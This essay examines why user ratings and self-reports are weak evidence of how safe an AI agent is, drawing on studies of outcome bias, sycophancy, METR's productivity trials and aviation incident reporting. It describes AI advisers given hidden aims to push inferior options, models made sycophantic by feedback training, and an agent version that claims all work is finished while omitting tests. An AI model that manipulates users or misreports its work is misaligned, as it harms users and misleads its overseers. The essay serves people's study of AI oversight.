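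People often treat near-misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, had students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near-miss or failure. Participants gave similar ratings to managers who succeeded and managers who escaped failure by luck, and rated both significantly higher than managers who failed.

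Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near-miss changes what people do next. In one experiment, they showed every participant the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near-misses. Across the experiments, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that participants took more risk after a close call because the situation felt safer, rather than because survival had given them a rational reason to think the danger was smaller than expected. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, a user could correctly say that an agent's deletions carry a 1 per cent risk and still stop reading the requests.

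Pilots made a similar mistake in an experiment that PsyPost describes. They read about other pilots who took off into the same conditions, then rated those pilots' decision-making and how much risk they had taken. They gave better ratings to pilots who had an uneventful flight than to pilots who flew into bad weather and crashed, but gave very similar ratings to pilots who had an uneventful flight and pilots who had a close call.

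The same pattern may also appear outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their insurance lapse. The coding experiment's tentative evidence that programmers caught fewer errors after a single success would also fit this pattern, although that success was genuine.

### Blaming a careful overseer

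Outcome bias also works against people who oversee an agent well but meet a rare failure. Suppose 9,000 of the careful employees and 1,000 of the careless ones each oversee one task. The careful employees will let through about nine harmful errors and the careless ones about ten. A manager who reprimands all 19 will punish nine people who did their job properly and leave the other 990 careless employees thinking they did too.

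The manager would be right to suspect the 19 more than the rest, because more than half of the 19 were careless, compared with a tenth of all employees. The manager shows outcome bias if they learn that an employee checked thoroughly and still mark that employee down.

Baron and Hershey found that people judge a decision by its outcome even when someone else carried it out. In one experiment, a physician only recommended a procedure, and hospital staff performed it. Raters still predicted that physicians whose cases ended badly would be less competent in future, by an average of 3.4 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect is small, but the analysis included only people who had said the outcome should not influence this prediction.

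Users who expect to be judged by the outcome have a reason to protect themselves. A careful reviewer who missed one fault may play down how much they relied on the agent, or describe the fault as impossible to find. Reports collected after a failure can therefore mislead in a different way from those collected after a success.

### Judging decisions to rely on AI

Few experiments have tested for outcome bias in judgements of decisions to rely on AI. The most direct is Ismagilova and Ploner's *Ain’t blaming you* (2025). An investor handed a risky financial decision to another person, who could make it personally or leave it to an algorithm. The investor then rewarded or penalised that person, before or after learning how the investment had performed. The investment's performance significantly affected these judgements, whether the person or the algorithm had made the choice.

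*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) compared how people judged someone who had delegated a task to a human or to an artificial agent. After a good result, the choice made no difference. After a bad one, people judged the delegator less harshly if the machine had caused the failure. If users are equally lenient towards themselves, their reports may stay favourable even after some visible failures, but the study did not test that.

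People may also learn less from an AI system's record than from a person's. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 900 participants saw identical sequences of results attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher past success rate changed participants' beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human. A run of successes may therefore raise people's expectations of an agent less than the same run by a colleague would.

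In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people about regret and future reliance after they had followed or rejected advice from an AI system or a human expert. Every scenario ended badly, so the experiment cannot measure outcome bias, which would require good outcomes for comparison.

None of these experiments asked people to judge their own oversight of a multi-step AI agent. Baron and Hershey did not test how people judge their own decisions, but they cite older experiments in which unforeseeable consequences changed how much people said they had enjoyed a task they had agreed to do. That evidence makes outcome bias in users' reports likely, but its size is unknown, and people may excuse their own bad luck more readily than a stranger's.

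An employer can avoid much of the problem by asking users to rate their checking when they accept the work, before anyone knows how it turned out. Those ratings will still depend on how well users can judge their own checking.

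## Satisfaction scores as a measure of agent safety

Companies usually combine many users' ratings of an AI agent into a satisfaction metric. One common metric is the thumbs-up rate, the share of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that are thumbs-up, which leaves out users who click neither. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks and receives 270 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, its rate is 90 per cent, but only 3 per cent of its tasks were rated. Another metric is the average score from user surveys, typically on a scale of 1 to 5. Companies also track retention, the share of users who come back after a set period, and often treat it as a sign of satisfaction.

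Developers use these scores to decide what to release. In an A/B test, they give a new version to a random group of users, keep the old version for another group and compare the scores. They also use people's judgements in training. A common method is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

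P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

People are expected to choose an answer over one that scores a point lower about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the AI system to produce answers with high scores. This makes the system more accurate if people prefer accurate answers, but also more flattering if they prefer answers that flatter them.

### Ten thousand biased ratings

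Averaging thousands of ratings cancels out some of users' mistakes. For example, one user may give a 3 because they are in a bad mood, while another gives a 5 because they are in a good one. But mistakes that most users make in the same direction remain in the average however many people answer.

Call the rating that users would give if they knew everything the agent had done the informed rating. The average of n actual ratings is then:

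average = informed rating + shared bias + random error

The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by √n. Suppose the informed rating is 3.8, the standard deviation is 1, and unnoticed errors lead users to rate the agent 0.5 points too high. The average will be close to 4.3.

| Number of ratings | Standard error | 95% confidence interval around an average of 4.3 |
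|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.7 to 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.28 to 4.32 |

Only the interval from ten ratings includes the informed rating of 3.8. With 10,000 ratings, the company's estimate is very precise, but it is not an estimate of the informed rating.

Several distortions in users' reports are likely to push ratings up. Users don't lower their ratings for errors they haven't noticed, and they may be confident in work they have barely checked. In surveys months later, they may also remember the agent they chose too favourably and judge their decision to delegate by its results, which were mostly good. Other distortions push ratings down, as when a careful user runs into a rare failure and gives too low a rating, but there is no reason to expect these to offset the upward ones.

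A/B tests are more informative than a single average because comparing two versions of an agent removes the bias if it is the same for both. Often, though, the bias differs between versions. Suppose Version A tells users that it could not run two of the tests, while Version B also omits them but reports that everything is finished. Users give Version A an average of 4.1 and Version B an average of 4.4. With 10,000 ratings each, the difference is about 21 times its standard error. The company can be certain that users prefer Version B, and may release it even though it hides the missing tests.

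### Advisers with a hidden aim

In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 2026, most people praised AI advisers that had a hidden aim. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had posted an earlier version with detailed results, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second secretly aimed to promote an inferior option. The third had the same aim and a list of established persuasion techniques.

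About half the participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each of their three scenarios had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. One of the inferior purchases was a product that did not exist, and another had subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

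| Scenarios and adviser | Best option, before → after | Promoted option, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 6.22 → 7.22 | 5.53 → 5.74 |
| Financial, hidden aim | 6.41 → 5.81 | 5.54 → 7.04 |
| Financial, hidden aim and techniques | 6.49 → 5.15 | 5.89 → 7.55 |
| Emotional, neutral | 7.22 → 8.25 | 6.11 → 5.82 |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 6.88 → 6.71 | 5.75 → 7.19 |
| Emotional, hidden aim and techniques | 7.39 → 7.11 | 5.99 → 6.61 |

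(The neutral adviser promoted nothing, so its figures in the last column are for the option that the other two promoted.)

People came to like the best option more with the neutral adviser, but with either misaligned adviser, whose aim conflicted with the user's interests, they came to like the best option less and the promoted option more. According to Nonalgorithmic, the largest shifts towards inferior options in the published paper were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

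The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that participants chose unfavourable options "about five to eight times more often". These figures are ratios of odds, not of frequency. If 40 per cent of people prefer the inferior option after talking to a neutral adviser, the odds are 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by five gives 10 to 3, or about 77 per cent, so people would prefer the inferior option about twice as often.

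After the scenarios, participants rated their adviser on several qualities and commented on it in their own words. The researchers classified the comments by whether the participant had found the adviser helpful, and noted which participants suspected it of an ulterior motive.

| Scenarios and adviser | Found it helpful | Soundness (1–10) | Informativeness (1–10) | Suspected a motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
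| Financial, neutral | 39 of 40 | 7.58 | 7.92 | 0 |
| Financial, hidden aim | 33 of 38 | 7.45 | 7.89 | 5 |
| Financial, hidden aim and techniques | 30 of 38 | 6.71 | 7.34 | 11 |
| Emotional, neutral | 34 of 39 | 7.18 | 7.33 | 1 |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 32 of 37 | 7.76 | 7.89 | 3 |
| Emotional, hidden aim and techniques | 31 of 41 | 6.63 | 6.76 | 4 |

In the emotional scenarios, the adviser with only a hidden aim scored slightly higher than the neutral one for soundness and informativeness. Those gaps could be due to chance, but a company choosing between the two by these scores would have picked the misaligned one.

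The scenarios were hypothetical, and Sabour and colleagues measured stated preferences, not purchases. They also decided which options were best, though a participant might reasonably disagree about how to handle a quarrel. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided this problem by offering people two virtual index funds, one better than the other in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It had just as much influence when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

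### How much praise and complaints reveal

In the financial scenarios, people called the neutral adviser helpful 97.5 per cent of the time and the adviser with only a hidden aim 86.8 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.975 ÷ 0.868, or about 1.12, so a single favourable opinion is weak evidence of which adviser a person had.

If someone thinks an adviser is equally likely to be neutral or misaligned, hearing it called helpful should raise their estimate of the chance that it is neutral from 50 to only 53 per cent.

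Complaints were more informative. Five of 38 people (13.2 per cent) did not find the misaligned adviser helpful, compared with one of 40 (2.5 per cent) for the neutral one. A complaint was therefore about 5.3 times as likely with the misaligned adviser, and would raise the chance of misalignment from 50 to 84 per cent.

Praise is weak evidence that an adviser is safe when people also praise misaligned advisers. If 86.8 per cent of people call a misaligned adviser helpful and everyone praises a neutral one, praise is still only 1 ÷ 0.868, or 1.15, times as likely for the neutral adviser. Complaints can be stronger evidence of misalignment, because the equivalent ratio has no upper limit as complaints about the neutral adviser become rarer.

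The 5.3 ratio is fragile, however, because only one person was unhappy with the neutral adviser. One more would have halved it, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the emotional scenarios, the equivalent ratio was about 1.05. Across both kinds of scenario and both misaligned advisers, 28 of 154 people did not find a misaligned adviser helpful, compared with six of 79 for the neutral one. Complaints were therefore about 2.4 times as common with a misaligned adviser, while praise was about 1.13 times as common with the neutral one.

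If only one adviser in 100 were misaligned, even a ratio of 5.3 would mean that a complaint raised the chance that a particular adviser was misaligned from 1 to only about 5 per cent. Most complaints would therefore concern honest advisers.

A specific complaint was stronger evidence than general dissatisfaction. Across all the scenarios, 23 of the 154 people with a misaligned adviser said they suspected an ulterior motive, compared with one of the 79 with a neutral adviser, a rate about 12 times as high. An employer who reads users' comments could therefore learn more than one who only counts clicks. But 85 per cent of the people with a misaligned adviser did not mention such a suspicion.

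With thousands of ratings for each financial adviser, a company could easily tell the neutral adviser's 97.5 per cent from the misaligned one's 86.8 per cent. But a company with only one product has no neutral adviser to compare it with. It can't rely on a fixed pass mark either, because 86.8 per cent is almost the same as the 87.2 per cent for the neutral adviser in the emotional scenarios. A pass mark that failed the misaligned financial adviser would probably also fail that neutral one.

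### Flattery as a training signal

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how it affects people and their opinion of the AI. Across three preregistered experiments, 2,405 participants received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done in a personal conflict.

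In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those given a sycophantic chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose chatbot disapproved of their actions. The sycophantic chatbot's users also rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. A company that tracked satisfaction and retention would therefore have preferred the sycophantic chatbot on both measures.

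In another of the experiments, participants read identical replies labelled as written by either a person or an AI system. They rated the replies higher for quality and trust when they believed a person had written them, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the replies influenced them. Users who give a reply a low rating may therefore still be influenced by bad advice in it.

People can also rate an adviser highly without acting differently after talking to it. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide about a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

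Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Their results show that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that tells them they were wrong, but not how a tactful, balanced reply would compare. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently.

Training on ratings like these may make AI systems more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, and cite a BBC report about an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it had made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to user feedback. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals it used to train GPT-4o, and concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main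 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still considered the clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Biased feedback from a minority of users can be enough to make an assistant more dishonest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that learned from its interactions with users, and found this effect when only 10 per cent of those users were biased.

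Users who know that a system flatters them cannot fully correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The adviser biases its answers towards what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users can allow for the predictable part of the bias, but they still learn less because the answers depend less on the facts. Similarly, an employer who knows that an agent's reports are too positive can discount them all, but still can't tell which ones conceal a failure.

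Ratings from real conversations suggest that users' opinions can change once they see the consequences. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used an automated method to search about 1.5 million conversations with the company's AI, Claude, for signs of disempowerment, meaning that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. The share fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had then acted against their own values or judgement. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they still held those beliefs and saw no reason to complain.

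Almost all this evidence concerns advice and conversation, so it may not transfer directly to agents that carry out tasks. Users can often test the result of an agent's work, and a pleasant manner will not satisfy a programmer whose code crashes. But users may see little of the work itself, whereas they see everything a chatbot writes to them. The trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues did involve an agent, but both options in each decision were defensible, so it can't show whether users would praise an agent that had steered them towards a worse option.

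### The people nobody asks

A satisfaction score includes only the people who answer. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent. It works well for 800 of them, who rate it 4.5 on average, and causes trouble for the other 200, who rate it 2. The overall average is 4.0. By the next survey, 80 of the 800 satisfied users and 150 of the 200 dissatisfied ones have left. The remaining 770 users hold the same opinions as before, but the average is now:

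(720 × 4.5 + 50 × 2) ÷ 770 ≈ 4.34

The score has risen by a third of a point even though the agent has not improved. If the users who leave are also the ones who notice errors, those who remain will catch fewer of the agent's later failures.

The retention rate would reveal this problem, because 23 per cent of users have left. It would reveal much less in a company that requires its staff to use the agent, since dissatisfied employees cannot stop using it. It would also be misleading if people return because the agent flatters them.

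Satisfaction scores also leave out people who are affected by an agent but never use it. Suppose a shop manager delegates 1,000 refund requests to an agent, which wrongly refuses 50 of them. The manager sees that costs have fallen and gives the agent five stars. Collecting ratings from more managers would not help, because none of them lost a refund. Asking customers would help, though some would not know they were entitled to the money.

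Flattery can also affect someone who never used the AI. Cheng and colleagues analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict. After disapproving replies from the AI, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after sycophantic replies. In a real conflict, satisfaction scores would not capture the effect on the person who missed out on an apology, because only the user could rate the chatbot.

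Satisfaction scores can miss serious harm to people other than the user. HKU Business School's *AI Sycophancy* describes how the chief executive of Krafton, a video-game publisher, consulted an AI system about a dispute with the founders of one of its studios. After repeated prompting, the system endorsed his thinking and helped him plan how to remove them. In March 2026, a Delaware court found that Krafton had invented its reasons for the dismissal afterwards and ordered it to reinstate the dismissed founder as the studio's chief executive. Until the ruling, Krafton's chief executive might well have rated the system highly, and a survey of users would not have reached the founders.

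Users are sometimes satisfied because the agent harms someone else. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, AI agents helped users commit fraud. Users committing fraud have good reason to give a thumbs-up to an agent that obeys and may give a thumbs-down to one that refuses, so in such cases a higher score can indicate a more dangerous agent.

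### The case for satisfaction scores

Developers can reply that satisfaction scores measure usefulness and shouldn't be expected to measure safety too. Usefulness matters, because an agent that nobody wants to use has little value even if it passes every safety test. Users are good judges of whether an agent saved them time, understood their request or annoyed them with questions. A sudden fall in the thumbs-up rate can also alert a developer to a fault within hours.

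Besides satisfaction scores, developers can use tests designed to detect manipulation, which can reveal harm even if the people affected are content. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind had 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India interact with a model about public policy, finance or health.

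This defence is good if a poor safety result can stop a release, but weaker if high satisfaction can offset that result. For example, a developer might score each agent out of 100, weighting satisfaction at 70 per cent and safety at 30 per cent.

| | Satisfaction | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 90 | 83 |
| Agent B | 95 | 60 | 84.5 |

The developer would release Agent B, although it is much less safe. If the developer first rejected any agent with a safety score below 80, only Agent A would remain. If several agents passed, the developer could then use satisfaction scores to choose between them.

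OpenAI also had evidence from expert testers before its 2025 update. It says some of them felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

Employers who buy an agent may have no test results for the way their own staff use it, which often puts them in a weaker position than its developer. Nonalgorithmic raises this problem for hospitals that survey clinicians about an AI system already in use. A high score shows that clinicians like the system, but they might like it just as much if they were missing its errors.

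## What users' reports can establish

An employer who stopped asking users about an AI agent would lose information that nobody else has. For example, only the programmer who asked an agent for a billing function knows whether they wanted a rough draft or code ready for customers. The programmer is also the best judge of how tiring the agent was to work with and whether its questions were annoying.

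Users can also supply what a log leaves out. Reynard, who ran a scheme through which pilots report incidents to NASA, argues in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that accident investigators are generally better at establishing what happened than why. Reynard recommends asking the people involved. A log might show that a user approved the deletion of a folder, but not that they mistook it for a folder of temporary files.

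Such explanations can be incomplete, as when analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent, but they can still be useful. If several users say they mistook the folder for temporary files, the developer can make the agent list a folder's contents before asking for permission to delete it.

### Events and verdicts

A user can report an event, such as the agent deleting a file they needed, if they notice that the file is gone and work out that the agent removed it. But they can't judge how well they oversaw the agent without knowing which errors its work contained, and they don't know about any errors they missed.

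Suppose an agent deletes a needed file in 1 per cent of tasks. Users report half of these deletions and wrongly report a deletion in 0.1 per cent of the other tasks, perhaps because they moved the file themselves. A report is then 500 times as likely when the agent has deleted a needed file as when it has not, so a report raises the chance of a deletion from 1 per cent to about 83 per cent. If the user reports nothing, the chance falls only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

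A user's report of an event can be strong evidence that something went wrong, even though a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing did. Complaints about AI advisers were more informative than praise for a similar reason.

Many answers mix reports of events with the user's own verdicts. A programmer who says "I checked it carefully and ran three tests" is reporting an event when he mentions the tests and giving a verdict when he says "carefully". An employer can ask what the tests were and give little weight to the word "carefully".

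### Incident reports in aviation

Aviation has collected event reports on a large scale for 50 years. In May 1975 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), invited people to report unsafe incidents and offered them limited protection from punishment. Many distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could discipline them, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no such power, to take over. NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. It removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for many accidental violations reported within ten days. Reynard found human errors in more than 70 per cent of reports from roughly the first 19 years, and most reporters were frank about their own mistakes.

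By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. After one alert, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. After another, an FAA office confirmed that two charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and arranged a correction. A single report can be enough in such cases because someone can check the chart. FAA officials told congressional investigators that they would not otherwise know about 95 per cent of the incidents revealed by NASA's system and a related airline system, according to InvestigateWest's *Free training*.

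The reports are much less useful for measuring how often incidents happen. NASA received about 400 a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but the danger of flying did not increase 22-fold. The FAA points out that some people have never heard of the system, that some groups are more motivated to report than others, and that people may not report incidents that seem minor. The offer of immunity also gives people who have broken a rule a reason to report. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine trends, though it calls them potentially very effective for identifying hazards.

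NASA warns in its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the details of the reports. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. A pilot's report is good evidence that the aircraft dropped, but weaker evidence of how far it dropped.

A company that collected incident reports about its agents would face the same limits. Twelve genuine reports of different deletions would show that at least 12 deletions had occurred, but not how many more there were.

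### Asking a random sample

A company could instead question a random sample of users, including people who would never volunteer a report. The National Research Council's *Sample Surveys* gives the example of a US crime survey that interviewed people in about 68,000 households in 2005. The survey covers many crimes that victims never reported to the police, and records effects on their lives that only they know about. An employer could similarly ask 200 randomly chosen users whether, in the past week, an agent had deleted anything they needed. Their answers would help estimate how often users notice such deletions, but not how often the deletions occur.

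Random sampling does not make up for bad questions. From 2001 to 2004, NASA surveyed pilots by telephone to measure how often unsafe events happened. The National Research Council found that some questions were vague and that others asked for information that pilots could have had only from an analysis after the flight. Pilots often rounded their answers, and many of their event counts were implausibly large. The Council recommended against using the published data to calculate rates or trends. The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2009) was less critical, concluding that NASA had designed the project appropriately but that sampling and other problems complicated the analysis.

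The Council's general advice was to ask people only what they can answer. Users can say whether they ran a test with a refund, but not whether they missed any errors.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The clearest comparison between users' verdicts and a measurement comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the study, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

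The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size was uncertain, but even at the lower end the developers were wrong to believe that AI had saved them time.

The measured times came from the developers, who reported how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these reports against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24 per cent based on the reported times and 25 per cent based on the recordings. The developers' reports of individual tasks were therefore accurate enough, on average, to reveal a slowdown that the developers missed in their overall judgement.

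A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI knows roughly how long it took, but never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI. Likewise, a user who says "I would have caught a serious error" is making a claim about something that did not happen.

The developers may have been right about things other than speed. After the study, 69 per cent kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Someone can reasonably prefer a slower but less tiring tool, so the developers' satisfaction could have been justified even though they were wrong about speed.

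The slowdown finding is now dated because it concerns tools from early 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant could accept that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found it much harder to believe that the models available when they wrote the post would do the same.

### What happened when METR tried again

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

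METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI might have helped most.

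Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against treating the 18 per cent figure as an established gain. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speedup of about 20 per cent, but only by choosing assumptions that favoured a high figure, to explore the effect of the missing data.

METR learned about the withheld tasks by asking users what they had done. It could not have found these tasks in the recorded times, because tasks that nobody submitted had no recorded times. The users' reports therefore exposed a flaw in an experiment designed to avoid relying on users' opinions.

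The reported times had also become less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long the first task had taken. People who oversee several agents at once may also struggle to say how long they spent checking each one.

### A survey with reasons to doubt it

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

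Speed and value differ because people take on different tasks when AI makes them cheap. METR gives the example of someone who spends 10 per cent of their working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the rest of their work, then:

speed gain = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9

This person can truthfully say they did 3.9 weeks' worth of work in one week, but if nobody needed the website much, the value of their work has hardly changed.

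METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual experiences or opinions.

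Even so, METR defends surveys as a complement to other evidence. Experiments are expensive, and standard tests of AI systems cover a narrow range of tasks. Surveys are cheap, reach many kinds of worker and can provide evidence on questions that would be very hard to study otherwise.

### Why a known bias cannot be subtracted

The developers in the 2025 trial were wrong by 39 percentage points. Subtracting 39 points from what developers say today would correct their estimates only if everyone overestimated by the same amount, whatever their tools and tasks.

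Suppose two teams each report that an agent cuts their time by 20 per cent, but it actually cuts Team A's time by 15 per cent and increases Team B's by 19 per cent. The reports overstate the saving by 5 and 39 percentage points, an average of 22. Subtracting that average from both reports gives a 2 per cent increase in time for each team, which is wrong for both and hides the difference between them.

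Research on phones and social media suggests that errors do vary in this way. A review in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use. The average correlation was 0.38, so people's answers accounted for only about 14 per cent (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use. If both measures followed a bell curve, the person who reported more use in any pair would really have used more about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

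Parry and colleagues also compared average reported use with average logged use in 49 cases. They were within 5 per cent of each other in only three. People overestimated in 23 cases and underestimated in the other 23, so the errors had no consistent direction that could be corrected for. Some studies found that the size of a person's error depended on how much they used the media or on their well-being.

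Logs have faults too, such as counting time when an app is only running in the background, and screen time is not the same as oversight. But people find frequent, habitual behaviour especially hard to recall, and approving an agent's requests can easily become habitual.

A bias can also change once people learn about it. METR's staff may have given lower figures because they had become more realistic or because they had overcorrected. Either way, subtracting the old bias from their answers would correct for it twice.

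### Better questions

These problems suggest ways to improve the questions that employers ask.

| Instead of | Ask | When |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you oversee the agent well?" | "Which parts did you read, and what tests did you run?" | When the user accepts the work |
| "Is the agent reliable?" | "Did it change or delete anything unexpectedly this week?" | Every week |
| "Are you a careful reviewer?" | "Did you check this more or less thoroughly than your previous task?" | When the user accepts the work |
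| "Are you confident in the result?" | "How likely is an independent reviewer to find a serious error?" | Before the review |

Asking people before the result is known avoids outcome bias, and their predictions at that stage can be informative. In the 2025 METR trial, developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But the same forecasts were wrong about whether AI would help, so asking early does not make up for what people don't know.

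Questions about specific acts are easier to answer accurately, and the answers are easier to check. The National Research Council thought that NASA's survey would have produced better data if pilots had consulted their logbooks, and users could look at the agent's history while they answer. Specific answers may also be more informative, as in the coding experiment, where the details of what people checked revealed far more than the fact that they had done some extra checking. But those details came from records of what participants did, and their own accounts might have been less accurate.

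Comparing people with their own baseline removes any bias that stays the same. If a user always rates their thoroughness b points too high, then:

change in rating = (new level + b) − (old level + b) = new level − old level

The National Research Council makes the same point about trends in pilots' reports, but cautions that the benefit could vary between types of event. In the coding experiment, thoroughness ratings were also more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing people. Comparing one user's reports fails if b changes, for example because the user has just read about overconfidence.

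Finally, an employer can score users' predictions once the truth is known. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A user who gives a 90 per cent chance that a function is correct scores 0.01 if it is and 0.81 if it is not.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, users get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a user believes the chance is 70 per cent, then by their own estimate, saying 70 per cent gives an expected score of (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21, while exaggerating to 90 per cent gives (0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.81) = 0.25.

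METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they later report. This could identify people whose expectations are repeatedly too high, but it would still compare one self-report with another. To find out whether users can tell good work from bad, the employer has to score their predictions against an independent check of the work. If serious errors are rare, that may take hundreds of predictions, because a user who always says the work is fine will usually be right.

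## Behavioural records of oversight

An employer can learn some of what users did without asking them. The software that runs an AI agent can record which requests a user approved, how long each request waited, which changed files the user opened and which tests they ran. It can also record when the user edited the agent's work, interrupted the agent or undid something it did. These records don't depend on the user's memory or on how the task turned out. But they measure behavioural oversight, and a user can check a lot and still miss the error.

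| Measure | Good oversight might look like | Poor oversight might look like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The user rejects harmful requests | The user approves everything | A reliable agent makes few requests worth rejecting |
| Time before approval | Longer for risky or complicated requests | A second or two for every request | The user was making coffee, or had already read the command |
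| Changed files opened | The user opens the important files before accepting | The user opens none | The user can't read the programming language |
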